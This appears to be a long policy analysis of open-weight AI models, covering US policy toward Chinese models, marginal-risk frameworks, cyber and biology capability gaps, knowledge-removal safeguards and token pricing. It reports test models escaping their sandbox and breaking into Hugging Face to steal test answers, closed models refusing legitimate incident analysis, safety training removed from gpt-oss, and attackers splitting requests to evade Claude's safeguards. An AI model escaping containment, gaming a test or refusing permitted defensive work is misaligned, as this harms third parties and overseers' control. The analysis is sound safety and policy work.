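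In July 2026, after the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers, a trade blacklist and limits on American cloud companies. The blacklist, the Commerce Department's Entity List, restricts what Americans may sell to a company but does not stop them from using its products. Z.ai is already on the list, but Hugging Face's staff still used one of its models to analyse July's attack on their platform. Sanctions could have barred Americans from signing the agreement that Moonshot requires of larger hosts. Limits on cloud companies would have affected the most users, since few organisations own the hardware to run a model as large as K3.

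The White House's accusations against Moonshot over distillation and chips gave officials a reason to act. On 22 July the director of the White House science office said the company may have run a covert platform for the distillation. If the accusation about chips is true, the natural remedy is tighter control of chips. That accusation does not show that Moonshot's weights are unsafe to use.

The administration did not adopt a general ban, and in August it exempted open-weight models from its voluntary testing. It had practical reasons for restraint, since American companies had no comparable domestic model to switch to and startups were lobbying against restrictions. President Trump also had a summit with President Xi in September, which may have made officials reluctant to start a public dispute. The DeepSeek order fits that explanation, because Mullin signed it in July but the government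 did not make it public until 19 October.

Since the summit, the administration has concentrated on government systems and chips. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. American businesses may still download Chinese weights.

### Whom a ban would stop, and whom it would help

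Amodei objects that attackers would ignore a ban while law-abiding companies obeyed it. This is a good objection to a ban meant to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, and it also applies to the House committees' evidence about Z.ai's model. But it does not address flaws in the model itself. If a model writes insecure code, the law-abiding company using it is the victim, and a ban on business use would protect that company.

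Other opponents argue that a ban would protect the leading American developers from cheap competition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security. Nvidia has its own interest in the matter, but the committees also concluded that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. Many customers barred from Chinese models would therefore have had to pay more for closed ones. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It also has a commercial reason to phase them out, because SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August.

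The arguments for origin-based rules are strongest for federal agencies and power grids, where a hidden flaw could do the most damage and the buyer can afford an alternative. They are weaker for a restaurant app. The *Just Security* article, by a CNAS researcher, opposes both a ban and indifference. CNAS (2026) had already proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release and set testing practices for cloud companies that host such models. A buyer could then judge Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own test results rather than those of a DeepSeek model from 2025.

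## How much danger an open release adds, and whether it helps defenders

Publishing a model's weights adds danger only if people can then do harm that would have been harder with search engines, older models or closed services. In 2024, the Commerce Department's NTIA judged open releases by this added harm, called marginal risk. Researchers who developed the main framework for measuring it explained on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that "marginal" means compared with the alternatives, not small.

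### Six steps for judging a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) breaks the comparison into six steps and applies them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Searching software for security flaws | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would do what? | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
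| 2. What could they do without open models? | Attackers already had automated tools | People used Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images of women |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Social media platforms can remove images |
| 4. What do open models add? | No known case by early 2024 | Many documented cases, and users can tune a model to depict one person |
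| 5. How easily can defenders respond? | Fairly easily, with the same tools | With difficulty, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better tools than attackers | Models already released will stay in use |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much risk an open release adds. It judges the added risk low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for making non-consensual intimate images. It also applies the steps to seven published studies of misuse and finds six of them incomplete. A study might show, for instance, that a model gives accurate information about pandemic viruses but not check whether the same information is already online. Such a study may be right about the model, but it doesn't show that the release added any risk.

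The conclusion about software dates from February 2024 and relied on the assumption that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have since become able to carry out whole attacks by themselves, so the conclusion no longer holds without new evidence.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 criminal groups try to break into hospital networks each year and 2% succeed with existing tools, for a total of 20 successful attacks. A new model would raise the success rate to 3% for any group that used it. If the developer publishes the weights, 400 groups use the model and succeed 12 times, while the other 600 carry on as before and also succeed 12 times. The total rises to 24, so the marginal risk of the release is four successful attacks a year. Counting every successful attack that involved the model would give 12, but eight of those would have happened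 anyway.

The added danger depends on what the developer would otherwise do. If it only sold access and its filters kept out half of the 400 groups, there would be 22 attacks. Publishing the weights adds two attacks compared with selling access, and four compared with shelving the model. The danger also depends on how much the model helps hospitals defend themselves. If they use it to repair their networks and cut every group's chances by a tenth, the total after an open release is 21.6. If they cut those chances by more than a sixth, the total falls below 20, and the release has made hospitals safer than shelving the model would have.

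Of these inputs, supporters and critics of open release mostly disagree about how many attackers a closed service keeps out and how much defenders gain. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the other benefits of a release, such as cheaper services, and cannot cover threats nobody has thought of.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 10% to the current number of attacks. If each release adds the full 10%, the first takes the hospitals from 20 attacks a year to 22, and the second takes them to about 24. After ten approved releases, they face about 52 a year, which is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original number. At Moonshot's pace of 99 days between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, ten releases would take less than three years.

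Comparing each new model only with the last one released can let risk build up gradually, because every approved release raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares this to a frog that does not notice the water heating up.

In their own safety policies, companies also choose whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. Some policies also let a developer weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. One careless company could then lead several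 others to weaken their protections at once. GovAI adds that a developer may misjudge its competitor's model, and that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users even when an equivalent model exists. Misjudgement is less likely when the competitor has published its weights, since anyone can test the model.

The Safety Report proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first, then measuring each addition against it. If the regulator in the example set a ceiling of 30 attacks, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. The ceiling works only if it binds every developer that could release a comparable model. If a foreign company published the fifth model, blocking an equivalent domestic release would prevent few attacks.

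Lawmakers therefore need to know both how much danger a release adds over the last one and how much danger there is in total. The increase shows whether blocking the release would prevent harm, and the total shows whether society can tolerate the result or must spend more on defence. The FRONTIER Act is vague about whether an existing open model counts as the baseline, which leaves this choice to the courts.

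A comparison made on release day can also go out of date, because users keep improving a published model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) proposes deciding in advance what would trigger a new comparison. It also reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with any baseline.

### The gap in hacking skill

The best available measurements concern hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

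AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, ranging from work a data analyst could manage to work that takes ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

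The second kind of test used a simulated company network, where the attacker had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

The networks had no human defenders and no alarms, so success in them does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It had not yet tested Kimi K3. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, gives a similar lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, the earlier Z.ai model.

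How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast models improve. AISI also measures the length, in hours of expert work, of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, with a lag of four to seven months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open ones can. The real difference in July may have been larger, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had jumped ahead of the trend in April.

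AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similarly capable model that nobody monitors. That time may already have run out for Mythos Preview. The American developer whose tests the House committees cited judged Z.ai's September model, which came five months after Mythos Preview, comparable to it.

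The gap protects people only to the extent that closed models keep attackers out, and their record is mixed. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. This supports the assumption in the hospital example that a closed service stops only some attackers. Developers of closed models can at least fix a weakness once they discover it.

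### What a determined attacker could get from gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 is the most thorough public attempt to measure how much danger one open release would add. The company's researchers acted as an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's two stages.

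In the first stage, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell almost to zero, while its scores on general tests held up. Others did the same without OpenAI's resources. Özcan and colleagues reported that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards had appeared since its release, and that Hugging Face offered thousands of such versions of open-weight models. AISI needed even less effort with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked again. Anyone judging an open release should therefore assume that the model will refuse nothing.

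In the second stage, the researchers tried to make the unguarded model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking).

| Area | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Extra training on expert questions and web research, then four tests | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on three; generally the best of the open models |
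| Biology, outside check | The non-profit SecureBio ran four further tests | About level with o3; three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web search |
| Hacking | Extra training on 264 competition puzzles | Little improvement, and below o3 throughout; no success in simulated networks without hints |

OpenAI had judged that o3 could not give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The researchers therefore concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available to the public, and that it posed little hacking danger. Extra hacking training hardly helped because the model mostly failed in general ways, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

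Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. That error made OpenAI's decision more cautious. But the study may also have understated the risk, since the researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for real attacks. They also warned that a series of releases could raise the total risk to a dangerous level even if no single release added much.

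The hacking result is now out of date. Ten months after OpenAI's study, GLM-5.2 could complete the first third of AISI's simulated attack. A competent agent can combine skills that a weaker one cannot, so improving a model's general ability can make it more dangerous even when its developer has taught it nothing about hacking.

### Biology

In 2025, closed developers began to treat their best models as a possible biological danger. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic science education to make weapons. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies could add filters and watch for misuse.

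By then open-weight models were close behind closed ones on the available tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of human experts. AISI has since reported in its wider review of trends that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at writing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

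AISI's review puts the overall gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. On that estimate, open-weight models with the general ability of ChatGPT Agent would have appeared by about March 2026, and they would have lacked the filters that OpenAI considered necessary. They may have been less useful for weapons, because a developer can remove some biological knowledge from a model.

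These tests also measure only answers, while an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for an attack. The models in those studies were far weaker than current ones, so the results don't settle whether current models give an advantage. A study today would need to compare novices who have an unguarded open model with novices who have a search engine and a closed model, and watch both groups do harmless laboratory work about as difficult as the work an attack requires.

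General-purpose models are only part of the risk in biology. According to Fattahi (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found misuse potential in 23% of high-performing specialised AI tools for biology. A law that covers models based on the computing used to train them would miss most specialised biology tools.

### What people have actually done

Sexual images are the clearest case of harm from open models. Kapoor and colleagues point to several incidents in which people used open image generators to make sexual images of identifiable victims. A closed image service can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily bypass the block. Open release added to the harm because older tools took more skill.

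The best-known misuse of AI for hacking involved a closed model. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude in a large espionage campaign. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the attackers split the attack into smaller requests and had Claude automate 80 to 90% of the work. This shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail against capable attackers.

The public record probably understates open-weight models' share of misuse, by an unknown amount, so it does not establish that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic could discover the campaign because every request passed through its service. If the attackers had used their own copy of an open-weight model, no supplier would have seen the requests, and the victims might never have learned which model was involved. The 2026 Safety Report found that misuse of open-weight models is harder both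 to prevent and to trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Since users can train away a model's refusals, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several small models from scratch. They searched the training text for words that often occur in material about biological threats and kept every document with fewer than two of these words. A program trained on examples labelled by experts then checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as dangerous. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second check and discarded every document with two or more of the words, about 8% of the main training set.

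The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and no better than chance on one test. The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted through 10,000 rounds of training, while earlier protections had generally failed within a few hundred. Further training on harmless text did not undo this resistance, though it did break a rival method that had trained the model to scramble its processing of dangerous material.

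The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on subjects outside biology. But a doctor or vaccine researcher who needs the knowledge it removed would have to find another model.

The experiment leaves several doubts. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive. Each attack took 17 hours on two data-centre processors, perhaps a hundred dollars' worth of rented computing and far below the budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find that information gains little from the model. That is reasonable for simple facts, but less so if the model can explain a difficult paper and correct the reader's mistakes.

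Partly filtering the training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training, and the model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which also had little effect on the model's hacking skill. Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because a model that writes and debugs software well has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

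AE Studio, an American software company, has worked with Anthropic on a way to avoid training two models, one with dangerous knowledge and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses all its knowledge to predict the next word, but the resulting changes go mostly or entirely into the virology module. After training, the developer can delete the module and the knowledge with it. A company could sell the complete model to approved laboratories and publish the weights without the module.

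The team trained models of 800 million parameters with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Deleting a module removed the subject almost as well as never training on it, and barely affected the model's general performance. Restoring the knowledge with further training was about as hard as teaching it to a model whose training data had been filtered to exclude it. A method that tried to erase knowledge after ordinary training failed this test. The modular method also worked better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject label, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

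The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters. The team measured how well the models predicted text and did not ask them to carry out tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will, according to its paper *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Some dangerous skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. For now, the method gives testers reason to check a developer's claim that it has removed a capability before accepting it.

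### The break-in at Hugging Face

The open letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides can cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models as evidence.

OpenAI was running an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks (OpenAI, 2026). It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters that protect its public service, so it could measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a link for installing software packages.

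The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software behind that link and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers. They used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to break into its production database and take the solutions. OpenAI found no sign of any aim beyond doing well on the test.

To Hugging Face, the intrusion looked like a criminal attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff later recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

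To work out what had happened, the staff needed a model to read thousands of real attack commands. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026). The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, where it deciphered most of the intruder's encrypted instructions. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any of the stolen passwords in the logs outside the company.

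Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at the time who the attacker was. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The incident is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. Software developer Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. GLM-5.2, the open model, trailed the closed models by several months but was still good enough to read the logs.

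The attack did not involve an open-weight model, however, so the incident is not evidence of how much harm attackers do with open models. Suppliers of closed models can also approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the incident. Advance approval would not have kept the stolen passwords inside the company, though, and it helps only teams that the supplier has vetted before an emergency. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on closed services.

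### Who gains from a published model

The marginal benefit of an open release, like its marginal risk, depends on what people can already use. A bank with an approved account at OpenAI or Anthropic already has a better tool than any open-weight model, so a new release adds little to its defences. The defenders who gain are those whom closed suppliers wrongly block, those who cannot send their data outside their organisation, and those who cannot afford the closed price. Among attackers, a release adds most for those whom closed suppliers successfully block. If suppliers become better at distinguishing defenders from attackers, open models will add less for defenders and more for attackers.

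Price matters to both defenders and attackers. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lowest price, a small hospital could afford to check its network every week, and a criminal could afford to attack many hospitals.

Software defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code and systems, while an attacker usually has to work from outside. A supplier that finds a flaw can fix it once and send the fix to every customer. OpenAI reported the flaw its models had found to the company that makes the package software, so other customers could be protected. However, an attacker needs only one weakness, and many organisations install fixes late. The four to seven months that AISI measured may be long enough for a large cloud company but too short for a hospital with old equipment.

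Defenders lack most of these advantages in biology, because they cannot patch the human body as they would software. Amodei expects that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and people in many countries waited much longer for a dose. An open model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to run the clinical trials and build the factories.

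Other defences in biology work without any model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Özcan and colleagues want governments to tighten this check as AI spreads expert knowledge. Vaccine researchers who need advanced virology could use a closed model under supervision. Most users and defenders would therefore lose little if published weights left out advanced virology. They would lose more if the weights left out hacking skill, because GLM-5.2 could help Hugging Face only because it could analyse how the attack worked.

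## What open weights do to prices

An open-weight model is usually cheaper to use than a closed one because its developer cannot control who sells it. A host must charge enough to cover processors, electricity and staff, but if it charges much more, customers can buy the same model from another host. The Manhattan Institute attributes much of the success of Chinese models to this competition, which pushes prices toward the cost of computing. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, so it can add a margin to help pay for training and earn a profit.

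In 2025, 16 hosts sold the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, an American service that routes customers' requests to the model and host they choose. Only OpenAI and Microsoft sold OpenAI's closed GPT-5 there, as Nagle and Yue point out in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Three companies sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through five services, all at the same price, which suggests Anthropic set the price. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens that summer, and open ones $0.23. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and smaller models are also cheaper to run. Competition therefore explains some of the gap, but the study does not show exactly how much.

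The licence also affects prices. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 let it seek a fee from larger hosts, and most of the first hosts matched Moonshot's own price. K3 was much cheaper than Claude Fable 5 but far from the cheapest open model. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee see such licences as a sign that Chinese developers have begun to make money from models they first gave away.

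### A hospital's monthly bill

Suppose a hospital drafts 5,000 discharge letters a month. Each takes 10,000 tokens of doctors' notes as input and produces 1,000 tokens of output, so the monthly total is 50 million input and 5 million output tokens. Dataconomy gives list prices for two models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 cost $0.30 and $2.55.

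With Opus 4.6, the hospital pays 50 × $5 plus 5 × $25, or $375 a month. With GLM-5, it pays a host about $28 a month. If the hospital ran GLM-5 itself, it might rent a server with eight data-centre processors. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, the server would cost about $17,500 a month, however little the hospital used it.

| Monthly use | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 through a host | GLM-5 on a rented server |
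|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 55 million tokens | $375 | $28 | $17,500 |
| Software company, 5.5 billion tokens in the same proportions | $37,500 | $2,775 | $17,500, if one server can cope |

The server becomes cheaper than Opus 4.6 at about 2.6 billion tokens a month, 47 times the hospital's use, and cheaper than the host at about 35 billion. Reaching 35 billion would mean processing some 13,000 tokens every second, day and night, which may be more than one server can manage. A host can come closer to full use because it serves many customers, while a hospital's server would stand idle most nights. An engineer's salary would raise both break-even points. A hospital is therefore unlikely to save money by running its own server, and the better reasons to have one are privacy and control.

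The saving depends heavily on which models the buyer compares. Uren reports that the House committees found American models costing up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. *China's cheap AI flood*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, gives a ratio of 89 for output tokens, but it compares Claude Opus 4.8, a flagship model, with DeepSeek's small V4 Flash. The gap is smaller between more closely matched models. AI Central's *The Undercut* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on tests of multi-step tasks at about a fifth of the cost. An OpenRouter employee quoted in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* put Chinese open models at 60 to 90% cheaper, which makes the closed models 2.5 to 10 times as expensive. That range is a better guide for most buyers than the largest ratios.

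### The savings that buyers passed up

Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers would save by switching from closed models to open ones that scored higher and cost less. They took prices and token counts from OpenRouter and scores from four standard tests, and looked for such matches in each week from June to August 2025. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, answered 75% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2. Wherever they found a match, they assumed that all of the closed model's use would move to the open one.

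The average price fell by about 70%, and the average test score rose by 14%. Nagle and Yue applied the 70% to the estimated $35.1 billion that buyers worldwide spent on this kind of access in 2025, and got forgone savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the market's size, and other ways of choosing the substitute, gave savings of between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, so this is a large extrapolation. Nagle and Yue expect that it understates the savings, because customers who choose a service for comparing models are probably more inclined than most to use open ones. They also accept that the tests may miss qualities buyers pay for, such as reliability or a large supplier that can be held to a contract. Some buyers may stay with closed models because of the cost of switching. Others wrongly believe that a Chinese model on an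 American server sends their data to China.

Open weights don't account for the whole $24.8 billion because, as Nagle and Yue note, buyers could have made some of the same savings by moving to a newer and cheaper closed model. They also estimated that, if no open models existed, users of those models would have paid an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. That is a better estimate of what a ban would have cost buyers directly in 2025, though it leaves out any rise in closed prices once the cheaper competition had gone. The cost would be higher today, because buyers now use open models much more.

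### Tokens and spending in 2026

Open-weight models carried about 60% of tokens on OpenRouter in autumn 2026 but took only 26% of spending, according to *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026) by Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights. The pattern is the same at Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway also routes requests to many models. Open models processed 29% of its tokens in June but accounted for under 4% of spending (Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026)). The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

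| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Average price of a closed token, as a multiple of an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 or more |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 8 |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 23% | 8 |
| OpenRouter, autumn 2026 | 60% | 26% | 4 |

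The last column is calculated from the other two. On OpenRouter this autumn, open-weight models handled 60 of every 100 tokens and received $26 of every $100 spent, or 43 cents per token on this scale. Closed models handled the other 40 tokens and received $74, or $1.85 per token, a little over four times as much. Buyers send bulk work such as sorting and extracting text to cheap models, and pay for expensive ones when a task is hard. The share of tokens is therefore the better measure of how much American companies rely on Chinese models, which handle about two-thirds of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic, while the share of spending is more useful for seeing who earns the money to train the next model.

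The average price paid per million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026. On Vercel, it rose almost 20% in May, held steady in June, then fell 13.6% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026) and 23.2% in August.

Much of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper models, and little came from price cuts on individual models. Among teams that used Vercel heavily in both July and August, the median cost per token fell only 7.6%. Prices for the best closed models went up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models two days after it joined the service. Some of the business also went to cheap closed models. Nine in ten of the teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and the most common replacement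 was Anthropic's own Opus 5, at about half the price. Anthropic still received 64% of Vercel customers' spending that month. Open weights have given buyers a cheap option for routine work, but there is little sign in the 2026 figures that they have forced down the price of the strongest models.

### What the routing services cannot see

When a company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, its requests don't pass through OpenRouter or Vercel and aren't counted in their figures. The House committees warned that such data could therefore "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. The committees' own figure, that open-weight models received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August, also leaves out this use.

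But the data also miss most closed use, because large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company. In autumn 2025 OpenRouter processed a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own service for developers averaged 8.6 trillion in October, according to *State of AI*, a study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter. Sinolytics adds that OpenRouter's customers are mostly independent developers and startups that watch their costs. Total use of open models is larger than the routers record, as the committees say, but open models' share of all AI use could well be smaller than the routers' data suggest.

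Products built on open models also make usage harder to count. When a programmer uses Anysphere's Composer 2, outside services may not record any use of the Chinese model it is built on. Nagle and Yue left all such adapted models out of their study.

### Whether the savings reach ordinary people

The evidence so far concerns buyers who pay by the token, many of them companies. Most people either pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot or use a free version, and Nagle and Yue excluded subscription chatbots from their data. Lower token prices reduce a subscriber's bill only if the chatbot company lowers its fee, and it may raise usage limits instead.

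Businesses have saved money. AI Central reports that Lindy, which sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending after putting 1,200 agents on Chinese models. Neither example includes a price cut for the companies' own customers. Companies in competitive markets would probably pass on part of a large saving eventually, but AI is often too small a cost for anyone to notice. The hospital that switched from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5 would save about seven cents per patient.

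People may gain in ways that price indexes don't capture. A shop that could not afford an AI assistant at the price of closed models might offer one, and someone with a good laptop can run a small open model for free. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that chatbots are worth $97 billion to users beyond what they pay. That estimate covers chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it does not isolate what open weights add. There is good evidence that open weights lower costs for businesses, but still no direct evidence that they lower prices for households.

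### Scarce computing, unpaid training and weaker results

A closed developer may charge high prices because it lacks the computing power to serve all its customers. It can raise the price until demand falls, and the extra money may go to whoever owns the chips. ChatGPT subscribers made a related argument when they sued Microsoft in October 2025, according to CNews' *Microsoft обвинили в искусственном завышении цен на ИИ* (2025). They allege that Microsoft used an exclusive contract to limit OpenAI's computing power and so kept ChatGPT subscriptions expensive. Their main evidence is that OpenAI's token prices fell 80% within weeks after it began buying from Google's cloud in June 2025. More efficient software or competition could also explain that fall, and lower token prices do not prove that subscribers had overpaid.

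The processor shortage alone cannot explain why open models are cheaper, because their hosts need the same kinds of processors. The shortage could explain part of the gap if closed models use more computing per token. The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their prices is computing and how much is margin.

Even a large margin would not prove that customers are overpaying, because a developer has to recover the cost of training, while hosts of open-weight models do not. MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that the platforms hosting Chinese models take the profits from their use overseas, and that the developers often get nothing directly. Using data from Hugging Face, the economists Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half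 of its immediate cost to developers. Developers must therefore expect a later return or have someone else cover the loss. The House committees point to heavy losses that Chinese state funds help to cover. The computer scientist Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models rely largely on work that closed developers paid for.

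This doubt is serious for future models but weaker for those already published. A developer that runs out of money can stop releasing weights or tighten its licence for the next model, but hosts can keep selling the old one at close to the cost of computing. The larger danger is that copying leaves closed developers too little time to earn back their investment, so they spend less on new models. That has not happened yet on Vercel, where Anthropic has taken at least 61% of spending every month since December 2025. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that the leading closed laboratories will become an oligopoly much like today's cloud companies, while the profits from open models will be spread among many smaller firms.

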